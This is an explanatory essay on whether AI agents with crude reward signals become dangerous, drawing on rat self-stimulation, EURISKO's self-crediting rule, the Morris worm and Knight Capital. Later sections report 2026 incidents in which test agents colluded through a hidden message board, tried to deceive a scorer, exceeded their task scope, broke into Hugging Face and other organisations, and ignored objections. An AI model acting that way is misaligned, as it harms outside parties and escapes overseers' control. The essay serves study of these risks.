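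The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own. A mouse's brainstem apparently contains a circuit that makes the mouse run when a dark blob expands overhead, which often means a bird is coming. No such circuit can respond directly to debt, exams or soy sauce, because people learn those concepts after birth and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will store them. So a person who understands the world in detail still gets rewards from much cruder detectors, as the cleaning robot does from its dust sensor.

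The innate part of the brain contains a great many detectors, so it may not be simple overall, even if each detector is crude. Byrnes compares it to the tedious sections of tax software, which list a separate rule for each situation.

### Disputes about the division

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, popularised the rival view that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem, such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or watching for predators. Cannell admitted that the same regions of cortex do the same jobs in nearly every human brain, which seems to favour this view. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, people aren't an example of simple drives guiding a general learner, and neither optimists nor pessimists can conclude much from the human case.

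*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, endorses Byrnes's division, but its author had proposed an intermediate position in 2016, that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. That would leave room for general learning but make the innate contribution much richer than "likes sugar, dislikes pain".

Byrnes's model also resembles the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a clever new cortex sits on top of an old reptilian core. Biologists have since rejected that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all its layers. Byrnes agrees that it is wrong, and thinks both of his subsystems are ancient and have grown more elaborate since. Even he and Cannell divide the brain differently, with Byrnes putting the amygdala in the learning subsystem and Cannell grouping it with the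 reward machinery.

People who accept this division can still disagree about whether a machine built on the same plan would be dangerous. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who holds a similar view of the brain, concludes that copying the cortex is safe because a cortex without drives has no goals. In Byrnes's paraphrase, such a cortex is like a map sitting on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins himself expects future machines to have some source of motivation, so their safety will depend on what that source is.

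### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The best-known demonstration that an animal can satisfy a drive without serving the drive's function began with a surgical mistake. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University wanted to stimulate a region in the middle of a rat's brain. Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds was new to the surgery and placed his first electrode well in front of its target. When he switched on the current while the rat was in a particular corner, the rat tended to go back there.

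HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces Olds's 1956 account of a test with a rat. The researchers gave it no food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. They stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, without going on to the food.

Milner then built a box with a lever that let a rat stimulate its own brain. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the results. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing the lever delivered current for the first three hours and did nothing for the next 30 minutes. The researchers counted how many 30-second intervals contained at least one press. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed regularly for long periods while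 the current was on. Rats with electrodes at some other sites avoided the current, and at still other sites it made no difference.

Rats pressed for electrical brain stimulation at widely varying rates. Olds wrote that the first rat in the box took two to five minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds, or roughly 720 times an hour. In another version of the box, rats stepped on a pedal about 25 times in the first hour because it was under the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, they pressed it 200 times an hour or more. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, cites Olds for rats that pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour, some for 24 hours without rest.

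A rat's reward system normally helps keep the rat alive, because it responds to things like food and water. The current triggered the reward system without providing either. The rat in the maze was like a robot with tape over its dust sensor, except that the researchers had created the loophole for it. People are clever enough to find such loopholes themselves. Cocaine, for example, acts on a brain region close to the one that Olds and Milner stimulated.

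The rats also did nothing to protect their supply of current. When Olds turned it off, the first rat in the box pressed the lever about seven times and then went to sleep. An agent with the same drive that understood the laboratory well would have had a reason to keep Olds away from the switch.

### Wanting and liking

Lever pressing shows that a rat will work for something, but not that the rat enjoys it. Neuroscientists now distinguish "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. For example, a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. Norgren explains that psychologists in Olds's time equated reinforcement with reward and reward with pleasure, so the public soon heard that Olds had found the seat of pleasure in the brain.

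Some results also cast doubt on the idea that rats seek as much stimulation as possible. In *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, two rats could choose between two levers. Both levers delivered a brief pulse, but one raised the current slightly for the next pulse and the other lowered it. The rats switched between them and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. In other experiments, rats worked to escape pulses that lasted more than a second or two. Rats even learned to escape a series of pulses that matched the one they had earlier given themselves.

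In *Cumulative Record*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who invented this kind of box, noted "puzzling differences" between self-stimulation and work for food. One explanation is that the current makes a rat more active as well as rewarding it. Atrens, Sinden and Hunt concluded that when every press delivers current, its direct effects on activity influence how vigorously a rat presses more than reward does.

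The rate of 5,000 presses an hour is therefore poor evidence of how much the rats valued the current. The maze result is stronger evidence, because a current that only made the rat more active wouldn't teach it which way to turn or make it stop before reaching the food.

### The case that crude drives are enough

People can refuse a reward in a way Olds's rats apparently couldn't. Many avoid an addictive drug because they expect to want more of it, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes discusses such people in the April 2025 essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Taking the drug would bring a high innate reward, but the person's learned values outweigh it.

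An optimist can find this encouraging, because it suggests that an agent trained with a crude reward needn't spend its life chasing that reward. Alex Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, came to reject the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that this idea had led him to misdirect thousands of hours of work on the theorems. If reward only shapes what an agent learns to care about, a child whose reward circuits respond to warmth and sugar can grow up to care about justice.

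The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that human innate drives are simple compared with a large trained network, yet usually produce adults with recognisably human values. They think AI developers are better placed than evolution was, because developers can look inside an AI system, alter it and run it through many simulated situations. Unlike a psychologist studying a person, developers can also reset the system's memory between trials so that it can't adapt to the tests.

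Pope also disputes one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat because those foods helped their ancestors survive, and many now eat too much ice cream. Yudkowsky treats this as a training process that went wrong. Pope answers that ice cream activates people's reward circuits, so people who eat it are doing what they learned from their rewards. He is right that the learning worked, but a designer who wanted healthy eaters and rewarded them for sweetness could still end up with unhealthy ones.

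### Social drives, equal power and institutions

Byrnes agrees that the part of the human reward system that makes people kind may not be very complicated. His objection is that nobody knows what it is. He sorts the drives that designers could give a machine into three groups:

- *Drives a general learner probably needs*, such as curiosity and perhaps an urge to pay attention to language.
- *Other human drives*, including hunger, fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness.
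- *Drives found in no animal*, such as an urge to increase a company's bank balance.

Byrnes expects developers to include curiosity because their systems won't learn well without it. He expects them to reward things like the bank balance because such rewards are easy to write and work well while the system is weak. He thinks they will leave out the social instincts, which they don't know how to write and don't need for a capable system.

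Byrnes bases this last claim partly on high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, learn science and correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but don't care about being honourable. This counts against Mitchell's view that general intelligence brings ordinary human values with it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Byrnes relies partly on a couple of people he knew and notes that sociopaths do seem to have some social instincts.

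In a discussion of his article, Cannell similarly said he expected a general learner with too simple a drive to end up something like a sociopath. He thought a paperclip maximiser was unlikely, because the idea of a paperclip is hard to write into the initial reward of a machine that learns all its concepts. He was more worried about drives that are very easy to specify, such as a drive to gain as much knowledge as possible.

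Byrnes also doubts that repeated testing would help as much as Pope and Belrose think. If a machine keeps learning after its tests, the machine people use is no longer the one that passed. Someone objected that if you had observed a man closely for a year, you would still know a lot about him after he read the morning newspaper. Byrnes conceded that you probably would, but thought a better comparison was a man who spends several years learning new jobs, and whose values might change along the way.

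People's drives are also only part of the reason they behave well. Most of us live among people about as powerful as we are, and someone who cheats his neighbours may lose his friends, his job or his liberty. Byrnes notes that appealing to violent sociopaths' interest in staying out of prison does seem to make them less destructive. An agent that no court or police force could restrain would have no such reason to behave well.

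Human drives can protect the weak from the strong, but they do so much more reliably when the strong already care about the weak. Europeans who reached the Americas had the same social instincts as anyone else and could have profited from peaceful trade, but they often killed or enslaved the people living there and took their property. By contrast, most working adults today could rob their frail parents but don't want to.

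### The Era of Experience

Whether simple rewards are enough has become a practical question for people who build AI. In April 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They predicted that agents would become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience instead of human data. The agents' rewards would come from things they could measure in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption or a user's heart rate.

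Silver and Sutton thought even one such signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because achieving a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. *Reward is enough* (2021), which Silver co-wrote, had similarly suggested that different rewards in different environments may have given rise to echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees.

They acknowledged that a single signal didn't seem enough to make an agent do what its users wanted. They proposed that a neural network should choose and combine signals to suit each request. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the formula would then change according to how satisfied the user was. In a podcast, Silver said that if such an agent began to make too many paperclips, it would notice people's distress and change course. He added that he didn't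 claim to have the answers. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the essay also argued that slow processes such as medical trials would hold back reckless progress.

Byrnes replied that an agent could hack any of these rewards. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug him to make him sleep longer, or threaten to kill him unless he exercised. Adding his satisfaction to the formula wouldn't help if the agent could threaten him into giving good ratings. Byrnes called the range of possible formulas "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argued that a clever way of choosing between them is useless if they are all dangerous.

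Developers normally deal with such tricks by switching the agent off, changing the reward and retraining it. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to make a lot of money, until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Silver's answer about paperclips has the same weakness, because it works only if the agent lets people's distress change its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about updating a proxy depends on a similar condition.

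Byrnes hasn't proved that every reward function of this kind is dangerous. He gives examples and invites others to propose one that he can't show to be dangerous. He thinks a safe one probably exists, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. He also exempts today's language models from much of his argument, because they learn most of their behaviour by predicting human writing. For the same reason, he takes their kindness as some evidence that they aren't secretly indifferent to people. An agent that learned mainly from rewards wouldn't get its behaviour from human writing in this way.

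Both sides have kept to their positions since. In *Foom & Doom 2*, from June 2025, Byrnes argued that these failures would come "roaring back" in a future kind of AI, because its designers would have to write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. In December he called for a new research field of reward design, and in February 2026 he published an essay titled "Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Silver has left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), the company reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round.

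### What one species can show

Nearly all humans inherited much the same innate drives, so the billions of people who have grown up with them are not billions of separate tests. Their example shows that at least one set of innate drives can make a capable learner fairly kind, but not how many other sets would. Many other mammals share our capacity for attachment, as Sarma and Hay pointed out, but they add limited evidence because they inherited it from the same ancestors we did.

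Human drives also come from a very long process of selection. Parents who felt nothing for their children tended to leave fewer descendants, and so did people whom nobody would live with. A developer who rewards an agent for profit uses a signal with no such history. But evolution selected only for reproduction, and kindness emerged because it happened to help. A developer who aimed for kindness and could inspect the results might produce it much faster.

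Evidence from humans is weakest for an agent far more powerful than everyone around it, because no person has ever had that much power. Dictators have come closest, and their record is discouraging. But even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him, can't copy himself, and eventually dies.

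## Incidents caused by simple programs and by AI agents

Unlike a dictator, a computer program can copy itself, and it doesn't have to understand anything to do so. Programs with no model of the world have caused serious damage through speed and access alone. These cases are a baseline for judging the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, which understood much more.

### The Morris worm

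On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes how the worm collected information about a computer's network and users, used flaws in other computers' software to break into them, and left copies that did the same.

Morris didn't want copies to pile up, so the worm checked whether a computer was already infected. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which cites court documents, he worried that administrators would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes. So he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

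This rule removed any limit on the number of copies. Suppose every computer on a network already has one copy at six in the evening, and each copy tries to infect seven computers an hour. All seven answer that they already have a copy, but one attempt still succeeds, so the number of copies doubles every hour. By midnight, the network would average 64 copies per computer. The rate of seven an hour is only an example, but whatever the rate, the number of copies would keep growing until the computers couldn't run any more copies.

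Computers slowed down as copies of the worm accumulated, and some stopped working altogether. Estimates of the number infected ranged from 3,000 to 6,000. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, give the size of the internet at the time as 60,000 computers, so the worm may have reached 5 to 10 per cent of them. It didn't delete any files or send stolen passwords to anyone, but the disruption lasted for days.

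Teams at Berkeley and MIT took the program apart to learn how it spread, and found ways to block it. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris and a friend had earlier sent an anonymous message with instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The worm had no goal system and couldn't have understood that it was out of bounds. It did harm because thousands of computers had the same flaws and it could exploit them faster than people could respond. The damage was persistent, since it continued after Morris wanted it to stop. Morris had also foreseen one of the administrators' defences and added the one-in-seven rule, which would have defeated it. This shows that a designer can build some resistance to correction into a program that is far too simple to plan it.

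### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program failed to stop trading when it should have. The program, a router, was supposed to receive customers' orders for shares and send smaller orders to the stock exchanges until the customers' orders were filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

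The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so on the morning of 1 August the eighth server ran the old function and began filling the same orders over and over.

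In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order and nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router. A router 100 times slower would have made only about 40,000 trades in the same time, leaving Knight with a much smaller problem to fix.

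Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but they didn't normally read such messages. After it opened, senior staff saw a large number of unexpected trades but couldn't quickly find their source. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so the router kept trading while staff looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to repeat orders too.

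This is close to Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner was ruined before he learned that he should have stopped production. Knight's router also had no goal system or representation of a boundary. The trading would have stopped as soon as someone disconnected the router, so the danger came mostly from its access to the market and from people who didn't know what to disconnect. Even after the orders stopped, Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

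Both cases support Wiener's claim that speed can make a simple error disastrous. They provide less evidence about a clever agent with a crude goal, because neither program searched for better ways to achieve anything. The worm couldn't have found a new flaw once administrators had fixed the ones Morris wrote it to exploit, and Knight's router couldn't have reconnected itself to the market.

### EURISKO

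A program that can search for new methods may find one its designer did not want. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, which used rules of thumb to make discoveries and could alter those rules and invent new ones. It reportedly designed good computer circuits and helped Lenat win a national wargame tournament, although he credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win.

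EURISKO gave each rule a number for its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. In a 1983 paper, *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*, Lenat described a rule the program had invented, which soon had almost the highest worth possible. He and his colleagues couldn't see why at first. They eventually realised that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

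Lenat found this sort of trick hard to prevent because the rules could have altered any safeguard he put in EURISKO's code. He finally added a small protected section that they couldn't change. The trick was an early case of reward hacking, with worth as the proxy. The rule didn't understand that it was cheating; EURISKO had tried many changes to its rules, and its scoring system favoured one that exploited the way it gave credit. The program's ability to rewrite itself made the trick possible, but the trick did no harm outside the program, so it fell below the lowest grade of danger.

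Lenat never released the source code. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that nobody had reproduced the supposed breakthrough in almost 30 years. He suggested that EURISKO might be another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. He invited other readers to help rebuild the program so that anyone could test it.

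Yudkowsky replied that he was glad the code was secret and didn't think anyone should rebuild it. He argued that a machine that changes itself can be safe only if its makers have a precise theory of what they are changing. EURISKO threw together whatever worked, an approach he called "a path that leads to shattered planets, if it were followed far enough". He added that EURISKO hadn't gone far enough along that path to be dangerous.

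Others found this absurd. One participant pointed to a 2005 paper in which leading researchers tested a complicated learning algorithm in a simulated playroom of 25 squares with a light switch, a bell and a toy monkey. He didn't expect anything in it to escape and take over the world. Another thought the fear itself was dangerous because it might stop people from writing the much smarter software that humanity would need to survive its other problems. Someone who wanted to rebuild EURISKO read Lenat's papers for half an hour and still couldn't tell how the main part of the program worked.

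Lenat had meanwhile moved on to Cyc, a long project to give computers common sense by writing down millions of everyday facts. After he died in 2023, a programmer found EURISKO's source code in a public Stanford University archive. The code has been available since then and has shown no sign of runaway self-improvement.

The sceptics were therefore right about EURISKO. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had said the program wasn't powerful enough to be dangerous, but a warning about a path "followed far enough" is hard to prove wrong. The agents that caused trouble in 2026 shared EURISKO's tendency to exploit the way people scored them, though they owed little to its design. They also had access to much more than their own code.

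### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated computers, which were meant to keep them from reaching the internet or one another. It also left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full ability.

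ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible because the known flaw can't give an agent access to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

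On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared service for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used the service to send more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

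Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also examine the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag without using the flaw. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it normally couldn't tell the others what had happened.

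The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. They looked for ways to replace the program they were supposed to attack, falsify their records or interfere with the scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's systems, and hundreds of others joined them.

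According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. The intrusion didn't improve OpenAI's scores.

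### What the agents wanted

METR used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most of them gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining useful access or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
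| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. It warned that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it hadn't checked the classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online.

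METR's reading better explains why so many agents continued after they had the right flag. An agent that only wanted the answers would have had no reason to continue. In that reading, the agents wanted to be sure that their answers would count, much as Bostrom's imaginary agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. That goal has no obvious stopping point, especially if the problem the agent is worried about doesn't exist.

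Passing the test was a crude goal because it gave no weight to Hugging Face or anyone else outside the test. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. The behaviour resembles the reward hacking that researchers have seen in the laboratory, but the model had many more ways to do it.

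But a single drive to pass the test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that could teach other agents about the scorer. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. One had a lot of computing left and hesitated to give it up, but agreed after other agents urged it to. Agents also wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective". OpenAI had trained agents to work together on the same task, and it suspects that they extended the habit to agents they were supposed to have no contact with. If so, this was closer to goal misgeneralization than to the pursuit of a simple reward to the end.

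The group was also less coherent than the word "swarm", which some agents used, might suggest. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One said it would go ahead with a risky plan unless somebody objected, then waited only about 40 seconds. Hägele and colleagues had found that models' errors became less consistent over longer tasks, and the agents here were often inconsistent too. The group still broke into a company, because a few successful agents could share their methods with hundreds of others.

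### Whether they knew it was wrong

Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models hadn't been explicitly trying to hack Hugging Face and might not have thought of their work as cheating. METR's later investigation contradicts this. The agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and many agents recognised that attacking another company was outside the task. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but also that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. It decided to continue.

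A few agents refused to take part. Others objected only to something less serious. Two agents, for example, had been using a computer that agents had broken into. One of them proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the other agents to object. The second vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent paused because it had authority to attack only its assigned target. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' work for any attempt to warn a human. It found that three to six agents had considered doing so and none had tried.

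This is stronger evidence than o3's answers in METR's earlier tests, because many of these agents raised the objection themselves before or during the attack. They understood that people wouldn't want what they were doing, which had some effect on a few of them but didn't stop most. They also failed to question their false belief about the scorer. Agents have the most reason to correct errors like this one, which harm their own goals, yet greater capability hadn't removed it.

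### What capability added and how the attack ended

Morris had to find the flaws that his worm used, but OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws themselves, combined them and changed their plans when something failed. The message board let them divide the work and pass on discoveries before their runs ended. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run.

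But the same skill can be much less dangerous in a different setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that normally accompany its models in ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't established that this would hold for every kind of task or for more capable models.

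OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. One of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating in this way, but the staff saw no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents used the software service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. It restarted its security tests on 7 July without the people in charge realising what the message board meant, and by the next day agents had built a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these events among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

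The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. They continued until an alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI hadn't applied its system for monitoring agents' reasoning to these tests. If it had, the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

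The incident clearly reached the second grade of danger, since the agents kept going for days while the people responsible for them didn't know there was anything to stop. It is less clear whether it reached the third. Agents often tried to get round automatic security checks, and METR found falsified commands in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. But these were small experiments aimed at the scorer, and METR found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive people. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent told the others and another decided to wait for the service to recover. The agents had developed some of the means to resist correction, but there is no good evidence that they wanted to avoid being shut down.

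### Other breaches during tests

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, left their tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

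A misconfigured test makes it harder to tell what was wrong with the agent. If the agent believes that a real company's computer is part of the exercise, it has made a factual mistake, and a better description of the test might prevent the attack. If it realises that the computer is outside the exercise and attacks anyway, its goal or training is at fault. In both cases, the goal of breaking in doesn't rule out targets that the test's designers forgot to exclude, and a skilled enough agent can breach them. The damage went beyond the test, but a breach alone doesn't show whether an agent would have resisted being stopped.

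In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity testing. METR cites it as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the behaviour can't be due entirely to a peculiarity of one OpenAI model. But an agent that uses a message board could fit any of the three grades of danger, or none, and it may not know that this isn't allowed.

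### How far the incidents can be trusted as evidence

People write long reports about failures that are large, visible and hard to keep quiet. Few people remember that Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, less than a year before its famous loss, because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set prices. Knight's router also handled about 1 per cent of all trading in American shares, mostly without accidents of this kind. A list of disasters leaves out those uneventful days, as well as failures that nobody noticed or chose to disclose.

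Even within one incident, the rate of bad behaviour can make the agents look fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on which agents one counts. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, about 3.5 per cent of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Most of the agents METR didn't study never used the message board, so we can't tell from its data how they would have behaved if they had found it.

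METR's investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says that the account notes every important omission.

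According to The Decoder, METR would like to see fuller investigations after such incidents. Investigators would try to find out whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training had caused its behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Its study of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover these questions.

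In the July incident, OpenAI had given a very persistent model impossible tasks, plenty of computing power and a shared service, and had left some safeguards off. To find out which of these mattered most, METR would have needed to put the same model in the same situation and change one of them at a time. It couldn't, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and blocked its own researchers from using it as well.

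## How alignment researchers use the mismatch and what remedies they draw from it

The Hugging Face incident alone can't show whether OpenAI's agents most needed a better goal, less capability or less access. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about which of these remedies matters most in general. Most accept that a capable agent with a flawed goal could be dangerous, but they disagree about whether people would notice the flaw in time to correct it and whether language models have already made part of the problem easier.

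### Getting the goal right first

The most demanding conclusion is that designers must get an agent's goal right before the agent becomes very capable. An agent has a reason to stop its designers from changing its goal, and if it can outwit them, they may be unable to fix a mistake they notice late. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made this a central argument of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but that those ideas must work the first time on a system that could.

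Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of system. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. They add that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, without any grand solution. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer.

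Their argument is convincing for faults that show up while a system is still only moderately capable. It doesn't help with a system like Yudkowsky's smile machine, which behaves well until it is strong enough not to need its programmers' approval. Even if its power grew gradually, there would still be a first time it could get away with something worse.

### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gave a reason to expect many faults of this kind. He predicted that some AI system would eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained for its most skilled feats, much as people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He called this a "sharp left turn" and expected the system's good behaviour to fail when it happened. In his phrase, capabilities generalise further than alignment.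 The system would need only the sort of general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees don't, and wouldn't have to rewrite its own code.

Soares thought skills and goals would fare differently because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think. A false belief leads to bad predictions in both chemistry and chess, so training tends to remove it. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those of its designers, because a system can reason well while pursuing almost any goal.

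He illustrated this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft. They also give good answers to moral questions, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of the systems makes the sharp left turn. Its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely lasts, because wishful thinking gets in the way of any goal. Shutdown also gets in the way of almost any goal, so its training to accept shutdown fails.

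His main evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which usually helped them reproduce. People eventually became clever enough to understand natural selection, but they didn't make reproduction their purpose in life, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions from an AI would not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he saw no reason to think a smarter chimpanzee would be more willing to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He also admitted that people who doubted him might remain unconvinced until it was too late, since he expected little further warning.

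This makes his prediction hard to test. The CoinRun agent, which still avoided obstacles but ignored the coin, is a small example of what he describes. But its designers could largely fix the problem by moving the coin in a few training levels, and nobody had made the agent more capable.

### Objections to the sharp left turn

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think training is more like a person's upbringing. For example, someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

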